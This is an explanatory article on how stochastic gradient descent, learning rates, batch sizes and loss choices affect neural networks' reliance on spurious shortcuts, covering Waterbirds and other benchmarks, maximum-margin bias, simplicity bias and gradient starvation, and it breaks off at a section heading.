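# Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent and robustness to spurious correlations

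## Shortcuts, groups and mini-batch training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training examples. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and training procedures like SGD reach some of these solutions far more often than others, even though the objective does not include this preference. This side effect is called implicit regularisation. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that accompanies the right answer without determining it, such as a background shared by most photographs of one animal. A network that relies on such a pattern may fit the training data as well as one that ignores it, in which case the training procedure determines which network results.

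In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) cite a medical example of this failure. Networks trained to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) relied on the presence of a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. They did poorly on untreated patients, presumably the ones doctors most need to find. Many remedies change the data or the objective, but in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training settings matter too. They argue that networks trained with SGD rely less on shortcuts when the steps are larger and the random samples smaller, while the same method without random sampling doesn't reduce this reliance and may even increase it.

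### Four groups of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to test group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Waterbirds has since become a standard test case. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land, so guessing from the background alone is wrong for 5% of the images.

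The bird is the core feature here, a property of the input that determines the label in both training and testing. Some papers call this the invariant or stable feature. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut, which goes with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) splits an input x into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, but the spurious part does not. So a background is spurious only relative to a test set that breaks its link with the label.

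A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset has two bird types and two backgrounds, which make four groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the group sizes among the 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Majority examples are those where the shortcut and label agree, here birds on their usual background, and the rest are minority examples. The minority share ρ is the fraction of training examples in the minority, which for Waterbirds is 240 out of 4,795, or 5%.

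Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, until it classified every training image correctly, including minority examples. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 60.0%.

Two such figures can stand side by side because the average weights each group by its size. The following numbers are invented, for a network tested on 1,000 images in roughly the proportions of Waterbirds:

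| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 750 | 735 | 98% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| Landbird on water | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The network gets most waterbirds on land wrong, and these twelve errors cost the average 1.2 percentage points.

Some experiments instead report unbiased test accuracy, the average accuracy on a test set where label and spurious feature are independent. Shrestha (2022) computes it as the mean over groups, which gives about 75% for the invented network. A network that used only the background would score 95% on average on data like the Waterbirds training set, 50% on an unbiased test set and 0% on the worst group. On a two-label task, an unbiased accuracy of 60% is therefore close to what total reliance on the shortcut would give, whereas a worst-group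 accuracy of 60% means that the network classifies 60% of even its hardest group correctly. Unbiased accuracy can also rise while one group gets worse, if the other groups improve enough.

The Waterbirds test set divides each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, so a plain average over the test images would be an unbiased accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues, and later LaBonte and colleagues, instead report an average of the group accuracies weighted by the training proportions. The 97.3% above is weighted this way.

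### The benchmark data sets

Most of the experiments on batch size, learning rate and optimiser use the same few data sets. Researchers still use them, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) has results on four of the six below. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and CivilComments contains online comments. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in colour. Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, also known as Dominoes, joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object or animal.

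| Data set | Label | Shortcut | Minority share ρ | Smallest training group | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 5% | waterbirds on land, 1.2% | worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 45% | blond men, 0.9% | worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity, such as a gender or religion | 38% | toxic comments without such a mention, 4.7% | worst-group accuracy |
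| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neither | negation word in the second sentence | 30% | entailments with a negation, 0.7% | worst-group accuracy |
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 2.5% | varies | unbiased test accuracy |
| MNIST-CIFAR | object in the photograph | digit | 10% | varies | unbiased or worst-group accuracy |

The shares in the first four rows follow from the group counts that LaBonte and colleagues give. Barsbey and colleagues chose the shares shown for Colored MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR; experimenters build these images themselves and can set ρ. Studies also differ in the measures they use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure throughout, including for coloured digits. For MNIST-CIFAR, *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a "decoded" worst-group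 accuracy, measured by fitting a new final layer to predict the answer from the features the network has learned.

For CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI the minority share says little about how hard the task is. Take CelebA. If "blond" goes with women and "not blond" with men, then every non-blond woman counts as a minority example, and there are 71,629 of them. But the non-blond faces divide almost evenly between women and men. The imbalance sits among the blond, with 22,880 women and 1,387 men. Gender alone is in fact a weak guide to hair colour in this set: about three quarters of the women are not blond either, so a classifier that knew only a person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. The trouble for blond men is that only 2% of the men in the training set are blond. On these three data sets the smallest group is the better thing to watch. (LaBonte and colleagues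 use "minority group" for every group except the largest within its label, and by that convention the non-blond men, 41% of the data, are a minority group too.)

Papers also differ in which CelebA attribute they describe as the label. Sagawa and colleagues use blond hair as the target and male as the spurious attribute, as do LaBonte and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues describe the reverse, with gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one. This may be a slip of wording, since they follow the earlier literature in their choice of measure. If the description is accurate, their network recognises gender and its scores are not comparable with the others. Below, hair colour is the label except in results from papers that describe a different label.

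Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on the smallest groups. The CelebA test set contains only 180 images of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found an accuracy of 41.1% on this group under standard training, compared with 94.8% on average. With 180 images, sampling error alone is nearly four percentage points either way. Pham and colleagues average each group's error over the last ten passes through the data, which smooths out fluctuations in training but does not enlarge the test group. A difference of two or three points between two learning rates on CelebA is therefore weak evidence on its own.

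### How SGD takes a step

The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. Classification networks mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the network grows more confident in the correct label, but it never reaches zero. With two labels, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs a single score f(x), cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). Ordinary training reduces the average loss over the training set. Papers often call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and use the name for the baseline that does not treat groups specially.

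The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes the opposite way. Write w for the parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and Bₜ for the batch of b examples that the procedure draws at random for step t. The SGD update is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ), with the sum over the examples i in Bₜ.

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and the batch size b is the number of examples behind it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For their standard Waterbirds run Sagawa and colleagues set η = 0.001 and b = 128 and trained for 300 epochs, which comes to about 11,000 steps. (They also used momentum, which mixes each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones.)

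Full-batch gradient descent (GD) is the special case in which every batch is the entire training set. Runs of GD from the same starting point follow the same path, but runs of SGD differ because they draw different batches. At a given w, the batch gradients vary around the full gradient, and they vary less as b grows.

This scatter is easy to see in a small group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. A batch of 128 images contains 1.5 of them on average, and about 22% of such batches contain none. At b = 32, the batch size that LaBonte and colleagues used on this data set, about 69% contain none. Most steps then use no images from that group, and the occasional step gives it much more weight than its share of the data. In full-batch GD, all 56 images contribute to every step, each with a weight of 1 in 4,795.

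The SGD step at a given parameter vector w, averaged over the random choice of batch, equals the GD step. Small batches add noise to the step but do not change its expected direction, so it is not obvious why they should lead to a different kind of solution. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) contrasts two explanations. Most earlier theory started from the fact that a larger learning rate η or a smaller batch size b increases the variance of the path. The alternative is that steps of finite length also bias the path, and that this bias builds up over many updates.

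### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation, broadly, is anything that steers training toward some solutions over others that fit equally well or better. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss. In weight decay, the familiar example, that term is λ‖w‖², a constant times the squared length of the parameter vector, so training must balance fit against keeping the weights small. Sagawa and colleagues kept λ at the customary 0.0001 in their standard runs. Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted everything, is a borderline case because an experimenter may choose it for the same purpose as weight decay. But it leaves the loss unchanged, and Sagawa and colleagues class it as implicit.

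A toy example shows how the update steps alone can favour one solution over another. Suppose a linear model has one weight for a core feature and one for a spurious feature, and its only training example has core value 1, spurious value 2 and target 1. Every pair of weights with w_core + 2·w_spur = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from (0, 0), the weights can only move along the direction of the input, (1, 2), because the gradient always lies along it. With a small enough learning rate η, they converge to (0.2, 0.4). This is the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, although the loss includes no penalty on large weights. It gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core feature because the spurious value is twice as large. A different starting point can lead to a different solution.

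Researchers studied implicit regularisation before applying it to shortcuts. According to *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur and colleagues were already studying it in SGD in 2015, when they showed that wider networks could generalise better. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found that the discrete steps of gradient descent act as a regulariser by penalising paths along which the loss has large gradients. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, trained networks on inputs in which only some components were relevant. Mini-batch SGD shrank the first-layer weights on the irrelevant components to zero, with an effect proportional to η/b. Full-batch GD also learned to approximate the target function, but it needed an explicit penalty to remove those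 weights. This result is only suggestive for shortcuts, because they carry a good deal of information about the label, unlike irrelevant components.

Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so underfitting does not explain its failure on new ones. Apart from some wrong labels, which LaBonte and colleagues mention, the bird alone determines the label of every image, so a network could have fitted the training set without using the background. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* asks more generally why ordinary training prefers the shortcut when the core feature alone can drive the loss to zero. Vasudeva and colleagues observe that a large network has many global optima and that different training algorithms may favour different ones.

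## How cross-entropy and margins favour the shortcut

Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to find classifiers with large margins among the many that fit a training set perfectly. An example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. With two labels, the margin is y·f(x), the quantity inside the logistic loss, and it is negative if the classifier gets the example wrong. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, dividing the margin by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary. Large margins often help on new data, but using a shortcut can be the easiest way to get them.

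### The drift toward the maximum margin

Suppose a linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data without error. Doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite set of weights minimises the logistic loss. Under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, and only their direction matters for predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose nearest training example lies as far from the boundary as possible. Equivalently, it is the shortest weight vector ŵ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

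ŵ minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

This happens because, for large margins m, the logistic loss and an example's weight in the gradient are both close to exp(−m). An example with margin 5 then counts about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. As the classifier's weights grow, these differences widen, until only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, still affect its updates. The weight vector ends up as a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition for the maximum-margin solution.

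The limit is the same for every starting point and every sufficiently small learning rate, unlike in the squared-error example above, where the starting point mattered. Soudry and colleagues also saw no change when they added momentum or random batches. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) reports that later work proved the result for stochastic gradient methods and extended it to neural networks, where the connection is more complicated. The limit does depend on the shape of the loss. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial leads to the maximum margin, but losses with heavier tails do not.

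Convergence is very slow. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + r(t),

where the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The training loss therefore falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by a thousand and the directional error by two. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while its validation error crept from 9.1% to 8.9%.

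For a linear model trained to the limit, therefore, neither the batch size nor a small learning rate would affect how much it relies on a shortcut. Real training stops long before that, so the model's reliance also depends on the path training takes. The effects described in the rest of this section occur even under full-batch gradient descent, without the gradient-variance penalty that mini-batch noise adds.

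### Four points and a slow correction

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, analysed a data set simple enough to solve by hand. Each input has a core coordinate equal to the label and a spurious coordinate of size B:

x = (y, Bz), where z = y with probability 1−ρ and z = −y otherwise.

This gives four points, like the four groups of Waterbirds. A linear classifier with weights w_y and w_z has margin w_y + B·w_z on majority examples and w_y − B·w_z on minority examples. Under the exponential loss exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, the average loss is

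C = exp(−w_y)·[(1−ρ)·exp(−B·w_z) + ρ·exp(B·w_z)].

To find the best shortcut weight for a given w_y, set the derivative with respect to w_z to zero. The factor exp(−w_y) cancels, leaving (1−ρ)·exp(−B·w_z) = ρ·exp(B·w_z), and taking logarithms gives

w_z = ln((1−ρ)/ρ) / (2B).

The shortcut adds B·w_z to each majority margin and subtracts the same amount from each minority margin. Whenever ρ is below one half, some reliance on the shortcut therefore lowers the training loss, however large the core weight is.

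With ρ = 0.05, as in Waterbirds, and B = 2, the best w_z is about 0.74 and B·w_z is about 1.47, since ln 19 is about 2.94. The classifier then gets every minority example wrong until w_y exceeds 1.47. Gradient descent passes through this phase. From zero weights, the first step goes in the direction (1, B(1−2ρ)) = (1, 1.8), so the spurious weight grows almost twice as fast as the core weight and the minority margin turns negative. With η = 0.001, the margin takes about 7,300 steps to become positive again. If the shortcut is weak enough that B²(1−2ρ) is below 1, the minority margin never turns negative during training.

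In the long run, the classifier stops relying on the shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier needs w_y + B·w_z ≥ 1 and w_y − B·w_z ≥ 1. Averaging the two conditions gives w_y ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). The minority share ρ doesn't appear in these conditions, because a margin condition is the same whether one example imposes it or a thousand do, so a single minority example is enough. With no minority examples, the solution for B = 2 would be (0.2, 0.4), as in the one-example problem of the previous section.

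Nagarajan and colleagues call the delay in reaching this limit a statistical skew. For B = 1 they solve the path exactly. After time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), the majority margin is ln(1 + 2(1−ρ)t) and the minority margin is ln(1 + 2ρt). With ρ = 0.05, these are 5.25 and 2.40 at t = 100, and 14.5 and 11.5 at t = 1,000,000, which is a billion steps at η = 0.001. Between these times, the spurious weight falls only from 37% to 11% of the core weight. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the gradient roughly follows the average example and the classifier learns the spurious correlation. Later gradients could undo this, but they are tiny by then.

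This leftover spurious weight does no harm on the original four points once the minority margin is positive, but it does harm if training stops earlier or if the shortcut is stronger in testing than in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested for the effect in neural networks by changing only the frequencies. They made two copies of an image set, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing, and then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Although duplicating images cannot change the maximum-margin classifier, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's strength and correlation than networks trained on the balanced one. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. By the same logic, importance weighting changes the path a linear model takes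 during training but not the classifier it converges to.

### When the limit itself uses the shortcut

In the four-point model, all examples lie at the same distance along the core coordinate. In real data these distances vary, which produces what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to the core features of handwritten digits and found that the required weight vector got longer as the number of examples grew. They don't explain this, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. Because the minority is small, separating it alone can take a much shorter vector than separating the whole dataset. A classifier that uses the shortcut for the majority and a little of the core feature for the minority can therefore have a shorter weight vector than one that uses only the core feature.

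In a simple dataset, majority examples sit at (1, 1) and minority examples at (3, −1) after each input is multiplied by its label. The first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the spurious one. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs weights (1, 0), of length 1, to give every example a margin of at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give every example a margin of exactly 1, and their length is only 0.71. The maximum-margin classifier therefore relies on both features equally, and longer training won't change this. It would place a new minority example at (1, −1) on the decision boundary.

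Nagarajan and colleagues turn the argument into bounds. Let κ be the length of the shortest core-only vector that separates the minority, divided by the length of the shortest one that separates all the data. For B = 1, and leaving out small correction terms, the spurious weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_z ≤ 1/κ − 1.

With κ = 0.04 the spurious weight is at least 0.6, and with κ = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. When the spurious weight is near 1, flipping the shortcut lowers an example's margin by about 2, which is enough to push a support vector well onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. The classifier's accuracy on digits with flipped shortcuts fell steadily as the training correlation rose, even though the core features separated the classes perfectly.

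A positive spurious weight need not ruin accuracy, however. In *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the classifier puts weight on the shortcut and still gets every test example right. Their own task is meant to show when minority accuracy drops below chance. They extend the four-point input with noise:

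x = (Bz, y, δ), where δ consists of d−2 independent standard normal numbers.

The noise represents the features unique to a single image. With 1,000 training examples, d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.1, they trained a linear classifier for 50,000 epochs, until it fitted the training set perfectly and the loss was around 10⁻⁹. On test data in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time, its accuracy was under 40% overall, with roughly 90% on majority examples and 30% on minority examples.

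The slow correction of the four-point model can't account for this. Without noise, and with ρ = 0.1, the minority margin turns positive once w_y passes about 1.10, well before the loss reaches 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to margins of about 20. Noise lets the classifier memorise individual examples. Suppose the noise weights are γ·Σ yᵢδᵢ, summed over the k minority examples. Each minority training example then gains a margin of about γ·d from its own noise. For every other example, the contributions have random signs and largely cancel.

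A rough count shows why this is cheap. Let the shortcut supply a margin of +1 on the majority, and hence −1 on the minority. The noise must lift each minority example by 2, which requires γ ≈ 2/d. The squared length of the whole weight vector is then about

4k/d + 1/B².

A classifier that uses only the core coordinate has squared length 1. With ten minority examples, d = 1,000 and B = 10, one that combines the shortcut with memorised noise has squared length 0.05. A maximum-margin criterion therefore selects the second classifier over the first, even though the memorised noise is useless on new minority examples.

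Puli and colleagues prove that, for a large enough sample with k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k), the maximum-margin classifier has B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. They stress that this can happen with fewer weights than training examples, so it does not require overparameterisation, which much earlier work blamed. The theorem does not cover their experiment, which has about 100 minority examples and d = 300. The condition on d would fail there even if C₁ were 1, and the formula in the proof puts C₁ in the hundreds of thousands at least. The theorem therefore shows that the limit can favour the shortcut, but the evidence that trained classifiers do so at ordinary sizes comes from the experiment.

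Later work supports the role of memorisation. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) adapted the same set-up and trained one classifier with the noise and one without. The classifier trained without noise first learned the shortcut and then shifted to the core feature, as the four-point model predicts, while the one trained with noise memorised the minority examples and never shifted. They also prove a version of this result for linear models with vanishing weight decay. In large samples, and under conditions on the strength of the shortcut and the number of noise coordinates, the classifier predicts the shortcut's value on new examples.

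Whether a large margin helps or hurts depends on the features it is computed on. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) considers refitting only a network's final layer on held-out data. During ordinary training the features of each class can collapse almost onto a point, but they stay spread out on held-out examples, where the maximum-margin classifier could be one that ignores the shortcut. The paper also cites a result that, under certain conditions, the maximum-margin classifier has the best worst-group accuracy. The proofs above are about linear classifiers, while *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task that no linear classifier can solve.

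### Losses that even out the margins

If training favours the shortcut because it raises the smallest margin while letting the others grow larger, one remedy is to require the same margin on every training example. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature meets this requirement. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for their noisy task when the number of weights d is smaller than the number of training examples n. They show that any linear classifier with the same margin b > 0 on all training examples must have core weight b and zero weight on everything else. Equal margins impose n equations on d unknowns, and because the noise is random and n exceeds d, only the core-only classifier satisfies them all. In networks with more parameters than examples, the equal-margin solution is no longer unique, so something else, such as weight decay, has to select one.

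They propose four losses called MARG-CTRL, short for margin control. Each loss falls as the margin m grows to a threshold, then rises beyond it. Here ℓ(m) is the logistic loss at margin m, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) is the sigmoid function.

- σ-damp: ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))), with a temperature T
- σ-stitch: ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, and ℓ(2u − m) if m > u
- marg-log: ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²)
- spectral decoupling (SD): ℓ(m) + λ·m²

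For σ-damp, the best margin is about 1.28T, where the damped input to the logistic loss reaches its maximum of 0.278T. The paper mistakenly gives this maximum as the margin itself. Spectral decoupling comes from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues, who derived it from a different argument.

In the four-point model, if the loss on a single example is smallest at a finite margin m*, the average loss is smallest when the majority and minority margins both equal m*. This gives w_y = m* and w_z = 0 for any ρ. For spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1, m* is about 1.18. Training can reach this minimum, whereas under cross-entropy the shortcut weight only shrinks relative to the core weight, which has to grow forever.

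Puli and colleagues compared their losses with ordinary training (ERM) and with two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model to identify examples likely to be in the minority, then gives them more weight when training a second. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses the first model's predictions to train a second network to produce similar representations for examples with the same label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen with group labels on the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

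| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| SD | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

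All four losses beat ordinary training in every column. The figures are averages over only two random seeds, and in the first setting ERM on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gain there is uncertain. The CivilComments gain is more certain because the baseline's spread is only 0.4 points. With group labels, the margin losses roughly match the better two-stage method on CelebA and CivilComments. Without group labels, they lead on all three data sets. That lead is probably their main practical advantage, along with epochs that take no longer than in ordinary training.

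These networks had more parameters than examples, so the uniqueness theorem does not directly explain the results. The preprint calls the bias toward maximum margins unsuitable for perception tasks, but the published abstract says only that it "may be unsuitable".

On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of the ERM baseline varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best run used a larger learning rate, and its selected model had a loss of about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples. A comparison run with a lower learning rate had clearly higher loss on the minority. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and strong weight decay make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, and so imitate a margin-control loss. This would link the learning rate to shortcut reliance without invoking batch noise, but the evidence is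 only two sets of loss curves.

Bayat and colleagues targeted memorisation rather than unequal margins. Their memorisation-aware training (MAT) trains two auxiliary networks on separate halves of the data, so that every example gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. MAT then calibrates these held-out probabilities and adds their logarithms to the main network's outputs during training. Examples with wrong held-out predictions therefore have a higher loss, even if the main network could memorise them.

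With group labels on the validation data, MAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 90.5% on CelebA and 74.0% on CivilComments, four to eight points above the best margin-control results. The comparison is loose because Bayat and colleagues did not include the MARG-CTRL losses in their main table, and their ERM baseline on CelebA was 47.2%, against 72.8% for Puli's group. Without validation group labels, MAT's score on CivilComments dropped to 68.1%, about the same as the 67.8% for spectral decoupling, but MAT still led on both image datasets.

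## Why networks learn the simpler feature first

Training stops far short of its limit, so the features a network learns first can matter more than those it would have at that limit. A linear model assigns each feature a single weight. A network can also learn features that no single weight can represent, such as the shape of a bird, but these usually take longer to learn.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate along the feature in five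 bands, which the paper calls a 5-slab.

One experiment used 50-dimensional data with one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. To test which coordinates the trained networks relied on, the experimenters shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. With the linear coordinate shuffled, the networks ranked examples no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates had no effect. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so the sample size and architecture were sufficient for learning them. The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck. Four standard image networks made no use of the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

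In these data sets the simple and complex features always agree, so no training example favours the complex one. Another experiment changed this by making the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples. A network that relied on that coordinate could then reach only 95% accuracy, while one that used the 7-slab coordinates could still reach 100%. Small fully connected networks used the linear coordinate anyway and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples where the linear coordinate was uninformative.

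That result is awkward for the idea that training settings can cure shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and kept the settings with the best validation accuracy. Using the complex features would have raised that accuracy, but no setting in the search achieved it. They add that this doesn't prove SGD incapable of it. (Vasudeva and colleagues find a weaker simplicity bias with the optimiser Adam.)

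Shah and colleagues also proved a small case, for a network with one hidden layer and data with a linear coordinate and a 3-slab coordinate. On the slab coordinate, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates, and the slab weights have barely moved. Informally, if −1 and +1 are equally common, the slab coordinate averages zero in both classes, so it has no linear correlation with the label for the network to learn in the first steps. Each batch in the proof holds a fixed fraction of the training set, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

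Counting pieces works for constructed data, where the features are known in advance. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that earlier demonstrations lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy loss is one reason that learning one feature can slow the learning of the next. An example with margin m has weight 1/(1 + exp(m)) in the gradient, which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. Once the shortcut has given the majority examples large margins, they contribute almost nothing to learning the core feature, even though they contain it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

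Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes that only a curved boundary could separate, and it learned a curved boundary. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not restore the curved boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in the space of its internal features and a small one in the space of its inputs, so this result need not contradict the drift toward large margins.

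Their theorem concerns linearised networks, which are so wide that the output stays close to a linear function of the parameters. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network has a response z to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if raising s₁ lowers the final response z₂. They prove that this happens whenever s₁ exceeds s₂, for two weakly coupled features and training with cross-entropy and weight decay. The features in the theorem are directions computed from the network's gradients, and they may not match anything a person would recognise, such as a bird or a background.

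This analysis led to spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared outputs from the previous section, as a way to uncouple the features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on a two-label version of Colored MNIST, in which colour agrees with the label for 80 to 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%. On coloured images with the digit erased, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned the digit shapes and was less confident about colour.

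On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. These gains fit the starvation account, but the penalty also evens out margins, so the margin account could also explain them. On Colored MNIST, the experimenters also tuned every method on the test environment.

Minority examples keep some gradient alive, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much. Suppose one part of a network has learned the shortcut as well as the logistic loss rewards, and the rest still outputs about zero. The best shortcut margin is then ln((1−ρ)/ρ) on majority examples and minus that on minority examples. (This is twice the value in the four-point model, which used the exponential loss and included a core weight.) A majority example now has gradient weight ρ and a minority example 1−ρ. Averaged over the data this gives

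(1−ρ)·ρ + ρ·(1−ρ) = 2ρ(1−ρ),

compared with ½ if there were no shortcut. The core feature's gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of 4ρ(1−ρ), which is 0.19 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.01. Half of what remains comes from the minority, however small it is.

### A linear shortcut against XOR

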